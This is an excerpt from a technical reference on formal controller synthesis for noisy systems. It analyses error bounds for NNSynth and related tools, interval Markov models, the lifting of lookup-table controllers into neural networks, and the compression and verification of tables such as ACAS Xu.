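These bounds get worse as the noise gets smaller, because the same shift in the mean changes a narrow distribution more than a wide one. In Sun and Shoukry's room benchmark, the cells are 0.4 degrees wide and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01 degrees. Starting from the corner of a cell instead of its centre shifts the expected next temperature of every room by about 19 standard deviations. The two distributions hardly overlap, so the total variation distance between them is practically 1 after a single step.

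Neither bound therefore supports the 95% that NNSynth reports for the rooms. The controller may still be good, since the temperatures stayed in the safe range for all 8 steps every time Sun and Shoukry simulated it, from 100 starting states. But the method was meant to improve on this kind of evidence from testing.

### What else the guarantee rests on

Even with a small margin, the theorem only covers the satisfaction probability averaged over starting positions. If that average is 90%, the system could still have no chance of success from 10% of the square, an area ten times the size of the goal. Alternatively, it could have a success probability of one half or less from up to 20% of the square.

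The derivation above bounds the error at every position, so it supports a stronger guarantee. For every position in cell q, the real satisfaction probability is at least $V_0(q)$ minus the margin. A designer can certify the cells where this bound is at least p and start the robot only there. This also avoids averaging over cells of unequal size, where a plain average weights small and large cells equally and so no longer equals the average over the square.

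The guarantee also depends on the learned model of the dynamics, because NNSynth treats the kernel from its Gaussian process regression as the true one. The margin covers the difference between the finite-state model and this learned kernel, but not the difference between the learned kernel and the physical system.

Errors in the learned kernel can build up over time. Sun and Shoukry describe the unknown part of the dynamics as a fixed function, but their kernel samples a new value for it at every step. Suppose the regression predicts no sideways drift, with a standard deviation of 0.3 units, and the robot actually drifts 0.3 units to the left at every step. After 16 steps, the model's independent errors largely cancel and give a typical displacement of 1.2 units, while the real robot is 4.8 units off course.

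More data would reduce the uncertainty but increase the margin. If the predicted standard deviation fell from 0.87 to 0.1, $L_\tau$ would rise by a factor of 650. The three main benchmarks don't show how much this matters in practice, because explicit equations define them all.

One way to handle an uncertain model is to require the guarantee to hold for a range of possible dynamics. Badings, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions*, build finite-state models for systems with imprecisely known parameters. The survey also describes a method that estimates ranges for the transition probabilities from samples of an unknown disturbance. More samples give narrower ranges, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

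NNSynth and AMYTISS also set small transition probabilities to zero. This is less worrying because the recursion multiplies each transition probability by the value of the landing cell, so a missing transition counts as a failure. As long as the program doesn't rescale the remaining probabilities, the computed probability of success can only be too low. Lavaei and colleagues use a density threshold of 0.001 for the robot in AMYTISS. If the tool applies it along each axis separately, it discards about 0.2% of the probability per step, or at most 3.4 percentage points over 16 steps. Dropping these transitions would be unsafe in a program that computed the probability of failure directly.

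### Local constants and adaptive grids

The original bound uses the steepest slope of the density anywhere in the state space. Soudjani and Abate (2013), in *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures for the Abstraction and Verification*, replace it with local constants. *FAUST²*, a tool presented by Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014), implements their method. For each pair of cells i and j, let $h(i,j)$ limit how fast the density at points in j changes as the starting point moves within i. If $\delta_i$ is the diameter of cell i and $\mathcal{L}(A_j)$ the volume of cell j, the error over H steps is at most

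$$\max_i \gamma_i \delta_i, \qquad \gamma_i = H \sum_j h(i,j)\,\mathcal{L}(A_j).$$

Distant cells now contribute almost nothing, because the density there is almost flat. For the robot, the sum over j is about 1.45 on a fine grid, compared with $\mathcal{A} L_\tau \approx 59$ in the original bound.

| Bound on the one-step error | One step | 16 steps | Cells for a margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
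| One Lipschitz constant for the whole square | 29.7 | 476 | 145 billion |
| Local Lipschitz constants | at least 1.0 | at least 16 | 170 million |
| Total variation | 0.16 | 2.6 | 4.3 million |

The local formula also shows where smaller cells would help most. *FAUST²* can start from a coarse grid, split the cells with the largest errors and repeat until the overall error falls below a threshold the user sets. The later tool *StocHy* (2019) implements the same procedure in C++.

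Adaptive splitting helps when the noise or the dynamics vary across the state space. It would barely help the robot, whose noise and movements are the same everywhere, because nearly all cells have the same local error and the procedure would have to split them all.

The examples that accompany *FAUST²* show how quickly the error bound grows with more variables. The first has two state variables, the temperatures of a room and its cooling water, and Soudjani and colleagues allow an error of 0.5 over only three steps. Adding a second room brings the number of state variables to three, and they set the permitted error to 12 to keep the grid coarse enough to display. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, this bound guarantees nothing, but they note that a user can ask for a smaller error, which takes more computation.

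### Interval Markov decision processes

An interval Markov decision process builds the error into the model, so the designer doesn't have to add a margin afterwards. For each cell q, input u and destination q′, it stores a lower and an upper limit that hold for every starting point in the cell:

$$\check{P}(q,u,q') \le \min_{x \in q} T(q' \mid x,u), \qquad \hat{P}(q,u,q') \ge \max_{x \in q} T(q' \mid x,u).$$

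In the example of driving right towards the goal, the limits would be 19% and 37%.

Synthesis then assumes the worst. After the controller picks an input, an imaginary adversary picks any transition probabilities that respect the limits and sum to 1. If $\Gamma(q,u)$ is the set of these distributions, the recursion becomes

$$\underline{V}_t(q) = \max_u \min_{p \in \Gamma(q,u)} \sum_{q'} p(q')\,\underline{V}_{t+1}(q').$$

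The minimum is easy to compute by giving every destination its lower limit, then assigning the remaining probability to the destinations with the lowest values, filling each up to its upper limit before moving to the next.

The true transition probabilities from any point in the cell are among the adversary's options, so the real system can do no worse than under the adversary's choice. By induction over the steps, $\underline{V}_0(q)$ is a lower bound on the real satisfaction probability from every point of q. This bound needs no Lipschitz constant.

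The difference can be large for the robot, even with the same cells of side 0.5, for which the best margin above was 2.6. Suppose that, with AMYTISS's factor of 10, the robot can aim so that its expected landing point from the centre of its cell is the centre of the goal. It then lands in the goal with probability 57% from the centre of its cell and 54% from a corner. If it can aim equally well after each miss, its chance of missing five times in a row is at most 2.2%, compared with 1.6% when every attempt starts from the centre of a cell.

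The intervals work well here because a miss does little harm, but they can be very pessimistic when neighbouring cells have very different values. The adversary may use the lower limit for one destination, as if the robot were at the left edge of its cell, and the upper limit for another, as if it were at the right edge. On the robot's grid, the lower limits for a single input add up to only about 61%, so the adversary can distribute the other 39% as it likes within the upper limits. Near the obstacle, it could assign much of that to cells where the robot fails.

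Repeating the recursion for the same controller, but with the adversary helping it, gives an upper bound. The gap between the bounds shows which cells are worth splitting. *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, 2015) uses such bounds to sort starting states into those that definitely, possibly and never satisfy a specification, and refines the partition to make the answer more precise.

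Later methods make this refinement depend on the specification. *Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) presents a method that splits selected regions to reduce the number of undecided states. Dutreix and Coogan (2022), in *Abstraction-based synthesis for stochastic systems with omega-regular objectives*, extend the approach to controllers and measure how far a controller may be from optimal. Their procedure refines the partition, aiming for a target set by the user. For the robot, such refinement could focus on cells near the obstacle, which error-based splitting would treat like any others.

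Computing the limits takes more work than evaluating the kernel once at the centre, because each pair of cells needs a minimum and a maximum. This is easy for the robot, since the extremes lie at corners or at the points closest to and furthest from the destination. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, solve a harder version in which neural networks describe the dynamics. They enclose each network's output between two linear functions over a cell and use these functions to bound the region where the next expected state can lie. If they enlarge that region to a box, they need to evaluate the transition probability at only a few points.

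Their method handles networks with up to five hidden layers and hundreds of neurons per layer. The guarantee again covers the learned model, not the physical system. If the network mispredicts the effect of an input, the intervals do not include the error unless the designer widens them.

Interval models also have no general formula that predicts how far the lower bound will fall below the real probability. Lavaei and colleagues list this as an open problem. A designer who gets a lower bound of 60% can compute the upper bound and split more cells, but may not know how many splits it will take to reach 90%.

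### Simulation relations

Unlike the methods so far, which compare probabilities, simulation relations compare whole runs of the real system and the model under the same noise. They are used to determine how far apart the two runs can drift when the model's state moves to the centre of its cell after each step.

Let S be the squared distance between the real state and the model's state. Suppose that for constants $\kappa < 1$ and $\psi$, the expected value of S after one step is at most $\kappa S + \psi$. The factor $\kappa$ describes how strongly the dynamics pull the two runs together, and $\psi$ covers the rounding. If both runs start at the same state and $\varepsilon^2 \ge \psi/(1-\kappa)$, then

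$$\Pr(\text{the distance reaches } \varepsilon \text{ within } H \text{ steps}) \;\le\; 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{\psi}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)^{H}.$$

For their heated room, Lavaei and colleagues find that the temperatures of the real system and the finite-state model stay within 0.5 degrees of each other for 100 steps with probability at least 98%. Taking $\psi = 0.00005$ in the formula reproduces this figure. In 10,000 simulated runs, the real system easily met the bound.

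The bound is cautious, as a direct calculation shows. With the same noise and heater setting, each step multiplies the temperature difference by at most 0.6 and adds a rounding error of at most 0.005 degrees. The difference therefore cannot exceed $0.005/(1-0.6) = 0.0125$ degrees, 40 times smaller than the 0.5 in the bound.

The greater the distance between the model and the real system, the stricter the specification the model has to meet. To ensure that the real temperature stays between 19 and 21 degrees, the model's temperature must stay at least $\varepsilon$ inside both limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ this removes half the permitted range, while 0.0125 would remove about 1%. For a reach-avoid task, the designer shrinks the goal and enlarges the obstacle by $\varepsilon$.

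This approach suits systems with little noise, because the result doesn't depend on how much two distributions overlap. But it needs dynamics that pull nearby runs together, and the robot's do not. If the real robot and the model apply the same input, the distance between them stays the same apart from rounding, which can add 0.25 units per coordinate at every step. After 16 steps they could be 4 units apart in each direction, and the goal is only 2 units wide. Reducing that gap to 0.1 units would take 2.56 million cells. The real robot could instead adjust its input to steer back towards the model's position, but then the synthesis would have to reserve some of the robot's speed and heading for corrections.

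Other simulation relations let the two runs separate with a small probability at each step but require them to stay close otherwise, so the designer can trade the probability of separation against the distance allowed between the runs. *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement* (Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate) applies approximate abstractions to linear stochastic systems and obtains a less conservative grid.

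### The sizes that tools can handle

A grid of 4.3 million cells with 441 inputs has 1.9 billion cell-input pairs, 15 times as many as the traffic benchmark, which took AMYTISS more than six hours on a single core. With AMYTISS's density threshold, the number of destinations per pair also rises, from about 130 on the original grid to about 350,000. The factored tables of Nazeri and colleagues, one per coordinate, would reduce these 350,000 entries per pair to about 1,200.

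Adding state variables soon makes such a grid impossible. With the same noise, range and deadline, a total variation margin of 0.05 would require about $8 \times 10^{13}$ cells for a system with four state variables, as many as in the largest benchmark of Nazeri and colleagues.

On the robot's finer grid, NNSynth's local search would cut the 1.9 billion pairs to about 430 million, but it would not reduce the number of cells, which determines how tight the guarantee is.

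## Lifting the synthesised controller back into a network

When the best controller near the trained network fails NNSynth's test, the loop needs a better network to search around. The failed controller is a natural starting point because synthesis has already improved on the network's choices. But it is a lookup table, and Sun and Shoukry's training method needs a gradient, which they say does not exist for a table. They therefore turn the table back into a network, which they call lifting, and resume training from there.

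### From table to network

To lift the controller, NNSynth runs the system with the table as its controller, records the input the table gives at each position and time step, and trains a network to reproduce those inputs. It then continues training on the expert's demonstrations or the cost function, as in the first round, before projecting and synthesising again. The lifted network only initialises this training, and nothing afterwards keeps it close to the table.

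The error analysis assumes that the network reproduces the table exactly at the centre of every cell, which is a stronger requirement than imitation. For the robot, the network must fit 24,320 examples, one for each of 16 time steps in each of the 1,520 cells outside the goal and the obstacle. Sun and Shoukry rely on a result from *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018), which studies how large a network must be to fit any given set of examples. In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron outputs the larger of zero and a linear function of its inputs.

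Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters are enough to memorise N examples. For the robot this is 156 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and its network has 172. But they also prove that networks this small need weights with very many digits. At an ordinary 32 bits per weight, the robot's network stores about 5,500 bits, whereas a table with 100 candidates per entry can hold about 160,000. Real tables are much more regular than random ones, so the network might come close, but matching the table exactly at every centre would probably take a larger network.

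### Five rounds of lifting

Sun and Shoukry tested lifting on the robot. In each round, they trained the network for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and then synthesised a controller. The average satisfaction probability was 30% after the first round and 64%, 82%, 88% and 90% after the next four. When they instead trained a network for 250 epochs without interruption and synthesised once, the average was 54%. The lifted version passed 54% in its second round, after 100 epochs.

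This is good evidence that lifting helps the search on this benchmark, but it's less clear why. Both versions train for the same number of epochs, while the lifted version gets five syntheses instead of one. Each synthesis can move an input only a limited distance from the network's output. Lifting makes the result the centre of the next search, so five rounds can reach much further than one. Some of the improvement might therefore appear even if retraining didn't improve the network. Lifting and synthesising repeatedly without retraining would test this.

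The designer could also simply widen the search. In a separate experiment, Sun and Shoukry varied the number of candidate inputs per cell, with these results for the robot:

| Candidates per cell | Average satisfaction probability | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 21 s |
| 16 | 81% | 24 s |
| 49 | 90% | 31 s |
| 100 | 96% | 48 s |

The lifting experiment probably used four candidates per cell, because its 54% is so close to the 55% here. If so, one round with 49 candidates does as well as five rounds of lifting. Widening the set of candidates takes little computation for the robot because it has only two input components. An arm with seven motors would have far more candidates, so moving towards a good controller in small steps could be more worthwhile there.

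Sun and Shoukry report the lifting experiment for the robot only and give a single figure per round, so the variation between training runs is unknown. All of the percentages are for finite-state controllers on the finite-state model. They did not test a lifted network alone, and NNSynth gave them no reason to, since its theorem certifies the finite-state controller and they describe the network as a guide, "not as the final produced controller". (The planner that Sun and Shoukry published in 2022 does run networks, together with a finite-state model.)

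A designer might still prefer to deploy the lifted network, which is much smaller than the table and changes its control inputs gradually as the robot moves. To transfer the guarantee, the designer would first need to know how far the network's control inputs can be from the table's.

### What the lift error measures

Take a position x in cell q, with centre $c_q$. As with the projection error, the network's Lipschitz constant L limits how far its input at x can be from its input at the centre. If c is the largest mismatch between the network and the table at any centre, then

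$$\|\mathrm{NN}(x) - \Psi(q)\| \;\le\; \|\mathrm{NN}(x) - \mathrm{NN}(c_q)\| + \|\mathrm{NN}(c_q) - \Psi(q)\| \;\le\; \tfrac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\lambda L + c.$$

Exact memorisation makes c zero. Integrating over a state space of volume $\mathcal{A}$, as before, then bounds the lift error by $\sqrt{\mathcal{A}}\,\tfrac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\lambda L$. Up to a constant, this is Sun and Shoukry's proposition that the lift error is of order $\lambda L$.

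Dividing the bound by $\sqrt{\mathcal{A}}$ gives a bound on the root-mean-square distance between inputs, which for the robot is at most 0.35 if L is 1. This average weights every part of the square equally, regardless of how often the robot visits it. The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs. A heading error of 0.35 radians may be harmless in open space but cause a collision next to the obstacle. Like the bound on the projection error, the proposition therefore does not directly constrain the satisfaction probability.

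### What a guarantee for the network would need

A bound on the network's satisfaction probability can build on an assumption and a theorem published by Lavaei and colleagues. They assume that the density of the next state changes at a limited rate with both the state and the input, and their theorem for finite-state controllers adds up one-step errors over the horizon. The extension to a lifted network and the calculations below for the robot and the heated room are original to this reference.

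Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance between the network's input and the table's at any position and time step. Let K be the kernel's sensitivity to the input, meaning the largest total variation distance between two next-state distributions per unit of distance between the inputs. If $W^{N}_t(x)$ and $W^{\Psi}_t(x)$ are the real satisfaction probabilities under the network and the table, then

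$$|W^{N}_t(x) - W^{\Psi}_t(x)| \;\le\; K\varepsilon + \max_{x'} |W^{N}_{t+1}(x') - W^{\Psi}_{t+1}(x')|.$$

The first term is the new error from the different input. As with the finite-state model, the errors add up over H steps, here to at most $HK\varepsilon$. The table itself can differ from the finite-state model by the margin $\varsigma$ of the previous section, which gives

$$|W^{N}_0(x) - V_0(q)| \;\le\; \varsigma + HK\varepsilon.$$

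For the robot, changing the input moves the expected next position by at most the size of the change. K is therefore $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}) \approx 0.46$, and the new term is $7.4\,\varepsilon$ over 16 steps. To keep this term below 0.05, the network must match the table to within 0.007 at every position and time step, although each input component has a range of 2. With AMYTISS's factor of 10, the tolerance falls to 0.0007.

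The heated room in the survey by Lavaei and colleagues is even more sensitive. At 20 degrees, changing the heater setting from 0 to 1 raises the next temperature by 15 degrees, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.6 degrees. Over the survey's 100 steps, the same margin of 0.05 would allow an error of 0.00005 in the heater setting.

This term adds to a finite-model error that may already be too large. *Automata-based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems* (2021) calculates grid-based error bounds for its examples, and all are well above 1 from dividing up the states alone. It notes that dividing up the inputs as well would make them larger.

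If the lifted network matches the table at every cell centre, $\varepsilon$ is at most $0.35L$ on the robot's grid, and the total margin is about $2.6\,(1+L)$, compared with 2.6 for the table. Projecting the lifted network gives back the same table, so the finite-state model assigns both controllers the same satisfaction probability. But away from the centre of a cell, the network also changes the input, which adds a second error to the one from the robot's position. With $L = 1$, reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 17 million cells instead of 4.3 million, assuming $L$ stays constant as the cells shrink.

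### A jump that finer cells cannot remove

Two neighbouring cells just in front of the obstacle have their centres at $(-2.75, 0.25)$ and $(-2.75, -0.25)$. Suppose the table assigns full speed to both, with a heading of +1 in the upper cell to pass above the obstacle and −1 in the lower cell to pass below it. A network that matches the table at both centres has to change its heading by 2 over a distance of $\lambda$, so its Lipschitz constant $L$ is at least $2/\lambda$. Halving the cell width doubles this bound, so $\lambda L$ is at least 2 however fine the grid.

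Because the network is continuous, its heading passes through zero somewhere between the two centres, and a heading of zero steers the robot straight at the obstacle. If this happens on the border between the cells, the robot has a 60% chance of colliding in the next step. Either of the table's headings would give a 37% chance from the same point.

More training cannot solve this problem, because a continuous network outputs a single heading at the border, while the table has +1 on one side and −1 on the other. The network's heading must differ from one of these by at least 1, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 1 and the bound $HK\varepsilon$ is at least 7.4. In general, $\varepsilon$ is at least half the largest jump between neighbouring cells.

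The average error does shrink, because the network is wrong only in a strip about as wide as a cell. For the table below, the jump runs 8 units from the left edge of the square to the obstacle. The network's heading changes at a constant rate between the two rows of centres and matches the table everywhere else.

| Cell side | Lipschitz constant L | Largest distance between inputs | Root-mean-square distance | Bound on root-mean-square distance |
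|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.058 | 1.41 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 1 | 0.018 | 1.41 |
| 0.005 | 400 | 1 | 0.006 | 1.41 |

The bound in the last column, $\tfrac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\lambda L$, stays constant because it uses the steepest slope for every cell, although only the cells along the jump have that slope. So although the average error goes to zero in this example, the proposition does not prove it.

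Such jumps are common in controllers found by optimisation. Near the line where the table switches, passing above and passing below are almost equally good, so a tiny change of position can reverse the choice. *Theoretical and Numerical Analysis of Approximate Dynamic Programming with Approximation Errors* (2014) points out that the best input can jump even when the dynamics and costs are smooth. Continuous approximators such as neural networks are guaranteed to approximate a function uniformly only if it is continuous.

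The jump may be unavoidable when there is an obstacle. In *Stability and Stabilization*, Sontag gives the example of a dog that wants to reach a cat on the far side of an obstacle and must at some point choose between left and right. For continuous-time systems, he traces this to a theorem of Milnor's, which implies that the starting positions from which a continuous controller stably reaches a target cannot form a region with a hole in it. An obstacle makes such a hole, so a continuous controller must fail from some starting positions. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a noisy robot that moves in discrete steps, but it suggests that the jump comes from the task and not from the grid.

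One remedy is to store the controller's decision. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) adds a logical variable that switches between control laws. A lifted network could similarly take an extra input that records which side the robot has chosen.

### How noise changes the picture

For a system as noisy as the robot, a small $\varepsilon$ is sufficient but stricter than necessary. After one step, the density of the robot's vertical coordinate is at most 0.46. In the example above, this limits the expected distance between the two controllers' inputs to $0.23\lambda$ at each later step. Multiplying by K and the 15 later steps bounds the total loss in satisfaction probability by $1.6\lambda$, which is 8 percentage points for cells of side 0.05 and less than one point for cells of side 0.005. A robot that starts inside the strip can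 lose up to 42 more points in its first step.

This argument weakens quickly as the noise decreases. If the standard deviation fell from 0.87 to 0.1, the bound would be 75 times larger, and without noise there would be no bound. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct noise-free systems in which the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially and the expert is smooth. They show that a smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on the expert's runs can still have a larger error in operation than on those runs, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. In one of their simulations, applying no control eventually did better than every learned controller.

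Their result applies only when the learner does not know the dynamics, and they prove that ordinary imitation works if the expert's data are spread widely enough. Both points are encouraging for lifting, since NNSynth has a model of the system and the robot's noise spreads its runs. NNSynth can also easily look up the expert's control input at any position, because the expert is a table. It could run the lifted network, look up the table's input at each position the robot reaches, and add these examples to the training data, which is the idea behind the imitation algorithm DAgger.

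### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

Engineers face a similar problem when they replace model predictive control with a faster network. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) designs the original controller to tolerate control input errors up to a chosen size, then checks that the network stays within that limit. NNSynth could do something similar with an interval model. If the adversary may also replace the table's control input with any input within $\varepsilon$ of it, the resulting lower bound holds for every network that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the table.

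Later work derives the size of the error from the training data. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, prove that the error at any position is at most

$$(L_{\text{expert}} + L)\,d + \varepsilon_D,$$

where d is the distance to the nearest training example and $\varepsilon_D$ the largest error on the training data. Within a single cell the table is constant, so $L_{\text{expert}}$ is zero. With the cell's centre as the training example, the formula reduces to the lift error derived above. Their theorem needs a Lipschitz expert on the whole state space, however, which rules out a table that jumps at cell borders.

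To reduce L, the same paper penalises large weights during training and trains the network to match the expert's rate of change as well as its control inputs. On a simulated inverted pendulum, this lowered the network's Lipschitz constant and brought its closed-loop behaviour closer to the expert's.

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) drops the requirement that the expert be Lipschitz everywhere. It divides the state space into regions where the expert is well behaved and requires a sufficiently close training example in the same region. But the network is still continuous, so its error can be at most $\varepsilon$ on both sides of a border only if the expert's jump there is at most $2\varepsilon$. The theorem can therefore cover small jumps, but not the large jump between passing above an obstacle and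 passing below it.

Other methods limit the Lipschitz constant to improve robustness. *Cocktail* (2021) combines several expert controllers and distils them into one network, trained to have a small Lipschitz constant so that it is easier to verify. The resulting networks used no more energy than the combined controller. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) builds the limit into the network's architecture and tests it on a pendulum and the video game Pong.

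For a lifted table with a large jump, such a limit only shifts the error from $\lambda L$ to the mismatch c between the network and the table at the cell centres. A network with L fixed at 4 needs half a unit to change its heading from −1 to +1, whatever the cell size. As the cells shrink, $\lambda L$ goes to zero, but the network no longer matches the table at the centres near the jump, and c approaches 1.

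The designer can also measure the error of a finished network instead of bounding it in advance. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) uses mixed-integer optimisation to compute the exact worst-case error of a ReLU network that imitates a predictive controller. A lookup table should be easier to handle because it is constant in each cell. Solving one small optimisation problem per cell and time step would give the true value of $\varepsilon$ and show where the network differs most from the table.

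Rounding the robot's position to the centre of its cell before passing it to the network would avoid the problem between centres. The network's output could then jump at the cell borders, as the table's does, leaving only the mismatch at the centres. A designer could evaluate the network at every centre and rerun the backward recursion to certify exactly what the robot will execute. van der Velden (2020), in *Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers*, also certifies the network itself, by alternating training with verification on an abstraction. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (2023) instead trains a network to reproduce a finished table and keeps a smaller lookup table alongside it.

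## Replacing a verified lookup table with a network

NNSynth converts a table into a network so that training can continue. Some designers instead start with a finished table and want a network only because it takes less memory. Their task is easier in one respect, because the table lists the right answer for every case. They can therefore check the network on every case and store the cases it gets wrong.

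### Why synthesised controllers need so much memory

The robot's table has at most 25,600 entries on the original grid, which is small enough for almost any device. The finer grid that reduces the total variation margin to 0.05 has 4.3 million cells. Over 16 time steps, the table would have 69 million entries and take up about 138 MB at two bytes each. A third state variable with the same spacing would multiply this by about 2,000.

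Synthesis can need even more memory than the finished controller, because it also has to store the transitions. In *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani describe a car with five state variables whose transitions take up 364 GB, more than the 100 GB of memory on their machine. The controller they synthesised for the same car on a finer grid takes up 47 GB.

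### Storing the transitions in networks

Majumdar and colleagues assume bounded disturbances instead of Gaussian noise, so their finite-state model lists the possible next cells without probabilities. For each cell and input, these next cells form a box. A small network takes the cell and the input and outputs the box's centre and half-width. A second network does the same for the cells from which the system could have come.

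Both networks train on every cell-input pair, which the program reads from disk in batches. The program then compares the outputs with the stored boxes and records the largest error in the centre, $e^c$, and in the half-width, $e^r$. The corrected half-width is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r_{\text{NN}} + e^c + e^r.$$

The true centre is at most $e^c$ from the network's centre, and the true half-width is at most $r_{\text{NN}} + e^r$. The corrected box therefore contains the true box for every pair.

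Synthesis starts from the goal cells. The backward network proposes cells that might lead to the newest winning cells, and the forward network checks each proposal. A cell counts as winning if, for some input, the whole corrected box lies among the winning cells found so far. The search ends when a round adds no new cells. An enlarged box can make a winnable cell look lost but never the reverse, so the controller is correct for the finite-state model. (The paper also has a lemma that no winning cells are lost, but its proof treats the enlarged boxes as the true ones.)

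For the five-variable car, the two networks take 488 kB of memory instead of 364 GB. Computing them took about 50 hours, and synthesis took another five. The correction is crude because it enlarges every box by the worst error. Across six benchmarks, it added 59% more forward transitions on average. Majumdar and colleagues also tried networks that predict the corners of the box as grid positions, with a separate table for the pairs they get wrong. This cut the extra transitions to 3% but raised the memory for the car to 33 MB.

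### A network with a table of exceptions

The finished controller often allows several inputs in the same cell. If the valid inputs are −3, −2, 2 and 3, for example, a network trained to imitate them with squared error would again tend towards their average, 0, which is invalid. Majumdar and colleagues instead train a network to score every available input, with all four valid inputs marked as correct. The controller applies the highest-scoring input. The scores change continuously with the state, but the chosen input can jump from −2 to 2, which a lifted network with a continuous output cannot do.

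After training, a program runs the network on every winning cell. If the top-scoring input for a cell is invalid, the program stores the cell and its valid inputs in a table of exceptions. In operation, the controller rounds the state to a cell and looks that cell up in the table. If the cell is not there, the controller runs the network.

Because the number of cells is finite and the program has checked them all, this construction needs no Lipschitz constant and no assumption about how well the network generalises. Any valid input the network picks will work, because synthesis only lists inputs that lead to cells added in earlier rounds, so each step brings the system closer to the goal. The compressed controller therefore wins from exactly the same cells as the original table.

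The guarantee holds only for the network, the rounding and the exceptions together. On a car with four state variables, the network alone picks an invalid input in 3.6% of winning cells. Any weakness in the finite-state model also carries over to the compressed controller. In these experiments the model came from sampled trajectories, so it is correct only with a stated level of confidence.

For the five-variable car, Majumdar and colleagues report a reduction from 47 GB to 1.5 MB, a factor of about 32,000. This overstates the saving. The 1.5 MB covers only the network and leaves out the exceptions, which are 0.45% of the winning cells. The 47 GB table lists every valid input, at about 28 bytes per cell-input pair, although the controller needs only one input per cell. The grid has at most about 280 million cells, so a plain array with one two-byte input per cell would take less than 0.6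 GB. At six bytes per exception, the network and its exceptions would take at most about 9 MB, which is still smaller than the array by a factor of 60 or more.

The same method would work for the noisy robot. If the network and its exceptions reproduce the table's input for every cell and time step, the satisfaction probability stays the same. A designer who wanted fewer exceptions could accept inputs slightly worse than the best, then rerun the backward recursion to compute how much the probability drops.

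### Compressing the ACAS Xu table

The best-known table of this kind belongs to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it issues one of five advisories to the aircraft that carries it (the ownship): clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven variables, including the distance and bearing of the other aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft and the previous advisory.

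Engineers used dynamic programming on an MDP to compute a score for each advisory in each state. The scores balance the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. The resulting table is optimal for the MDP, but nobody had proved that it prevents every collision.

The full table takes hundreds of gigabytes, and a thinned-out version with 120 million states takes over 2 GB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, wanted to get below 120 MB to run the system on existing avionics hardware, since certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Their first network took 2.4 MB and matched the table's advisory in 98% of states.

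Matching the table this closely required a special loss function. In many states the two best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. With ordinary squared error, the network reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. Julian and colleagues then gave a heavier penalty to errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, which increased the figure to 90–94%.

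The network took 50 times as long to evaluate as the table. A second version therefore used 45 small networks, each trained on the states with one of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and one of five previous advisories. Only one network runs at a time, which made this version slightly faster than the table.

Julian and colleagues compared the lookup table and the networks in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. The table led to a near mid-air collision in 1.47 of every 10,000 encounters, and the first set of 45 networks in 1.85. After they changed the training data and the loss function, the networks' rate fell to 1.45. That is only about 20 fewer near mid-air collisions than the table had in 10 million encounters, a difference that could easily be chance.

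### From single decisions to whole encounters

Simulation can miss rare failures, so researchers also tried to prove properties of the networks. Reluplex, an algorithm published in 2017, turns a ReLU network into a system of equations and searches for an input that violates a property. If none exists, the property holds for every input in the range being checked. One of the ten properties tested is that the network commands a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original study checked these properties on only some of the 45 networks. The networks are still a common benchmark, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses them to test bounds on the probability of a violation.

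Each of these properties concerns a single decision, so they do not establish that the aircraft will avoid each other. A network can command a correct turn now and a turn back ten seconds later. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gave the first sound guarantees for the networks and aircraft together, but did not completely prove safety.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a complete proof by working backwards from collisions. They made favourable assumptions:

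- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and at once.
- The sensors are perfect.

They also rounded the state to a grid before giving it to the networks, so they could check each network by running it on every rounded state. They divided the possible collision states into about 1.3 million sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the networks would have issued the required advisory. They repeated this step until either no earlier states remained, which proves that the collision cannot happen, or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, which means that the rounded system has an unsafe encounter.

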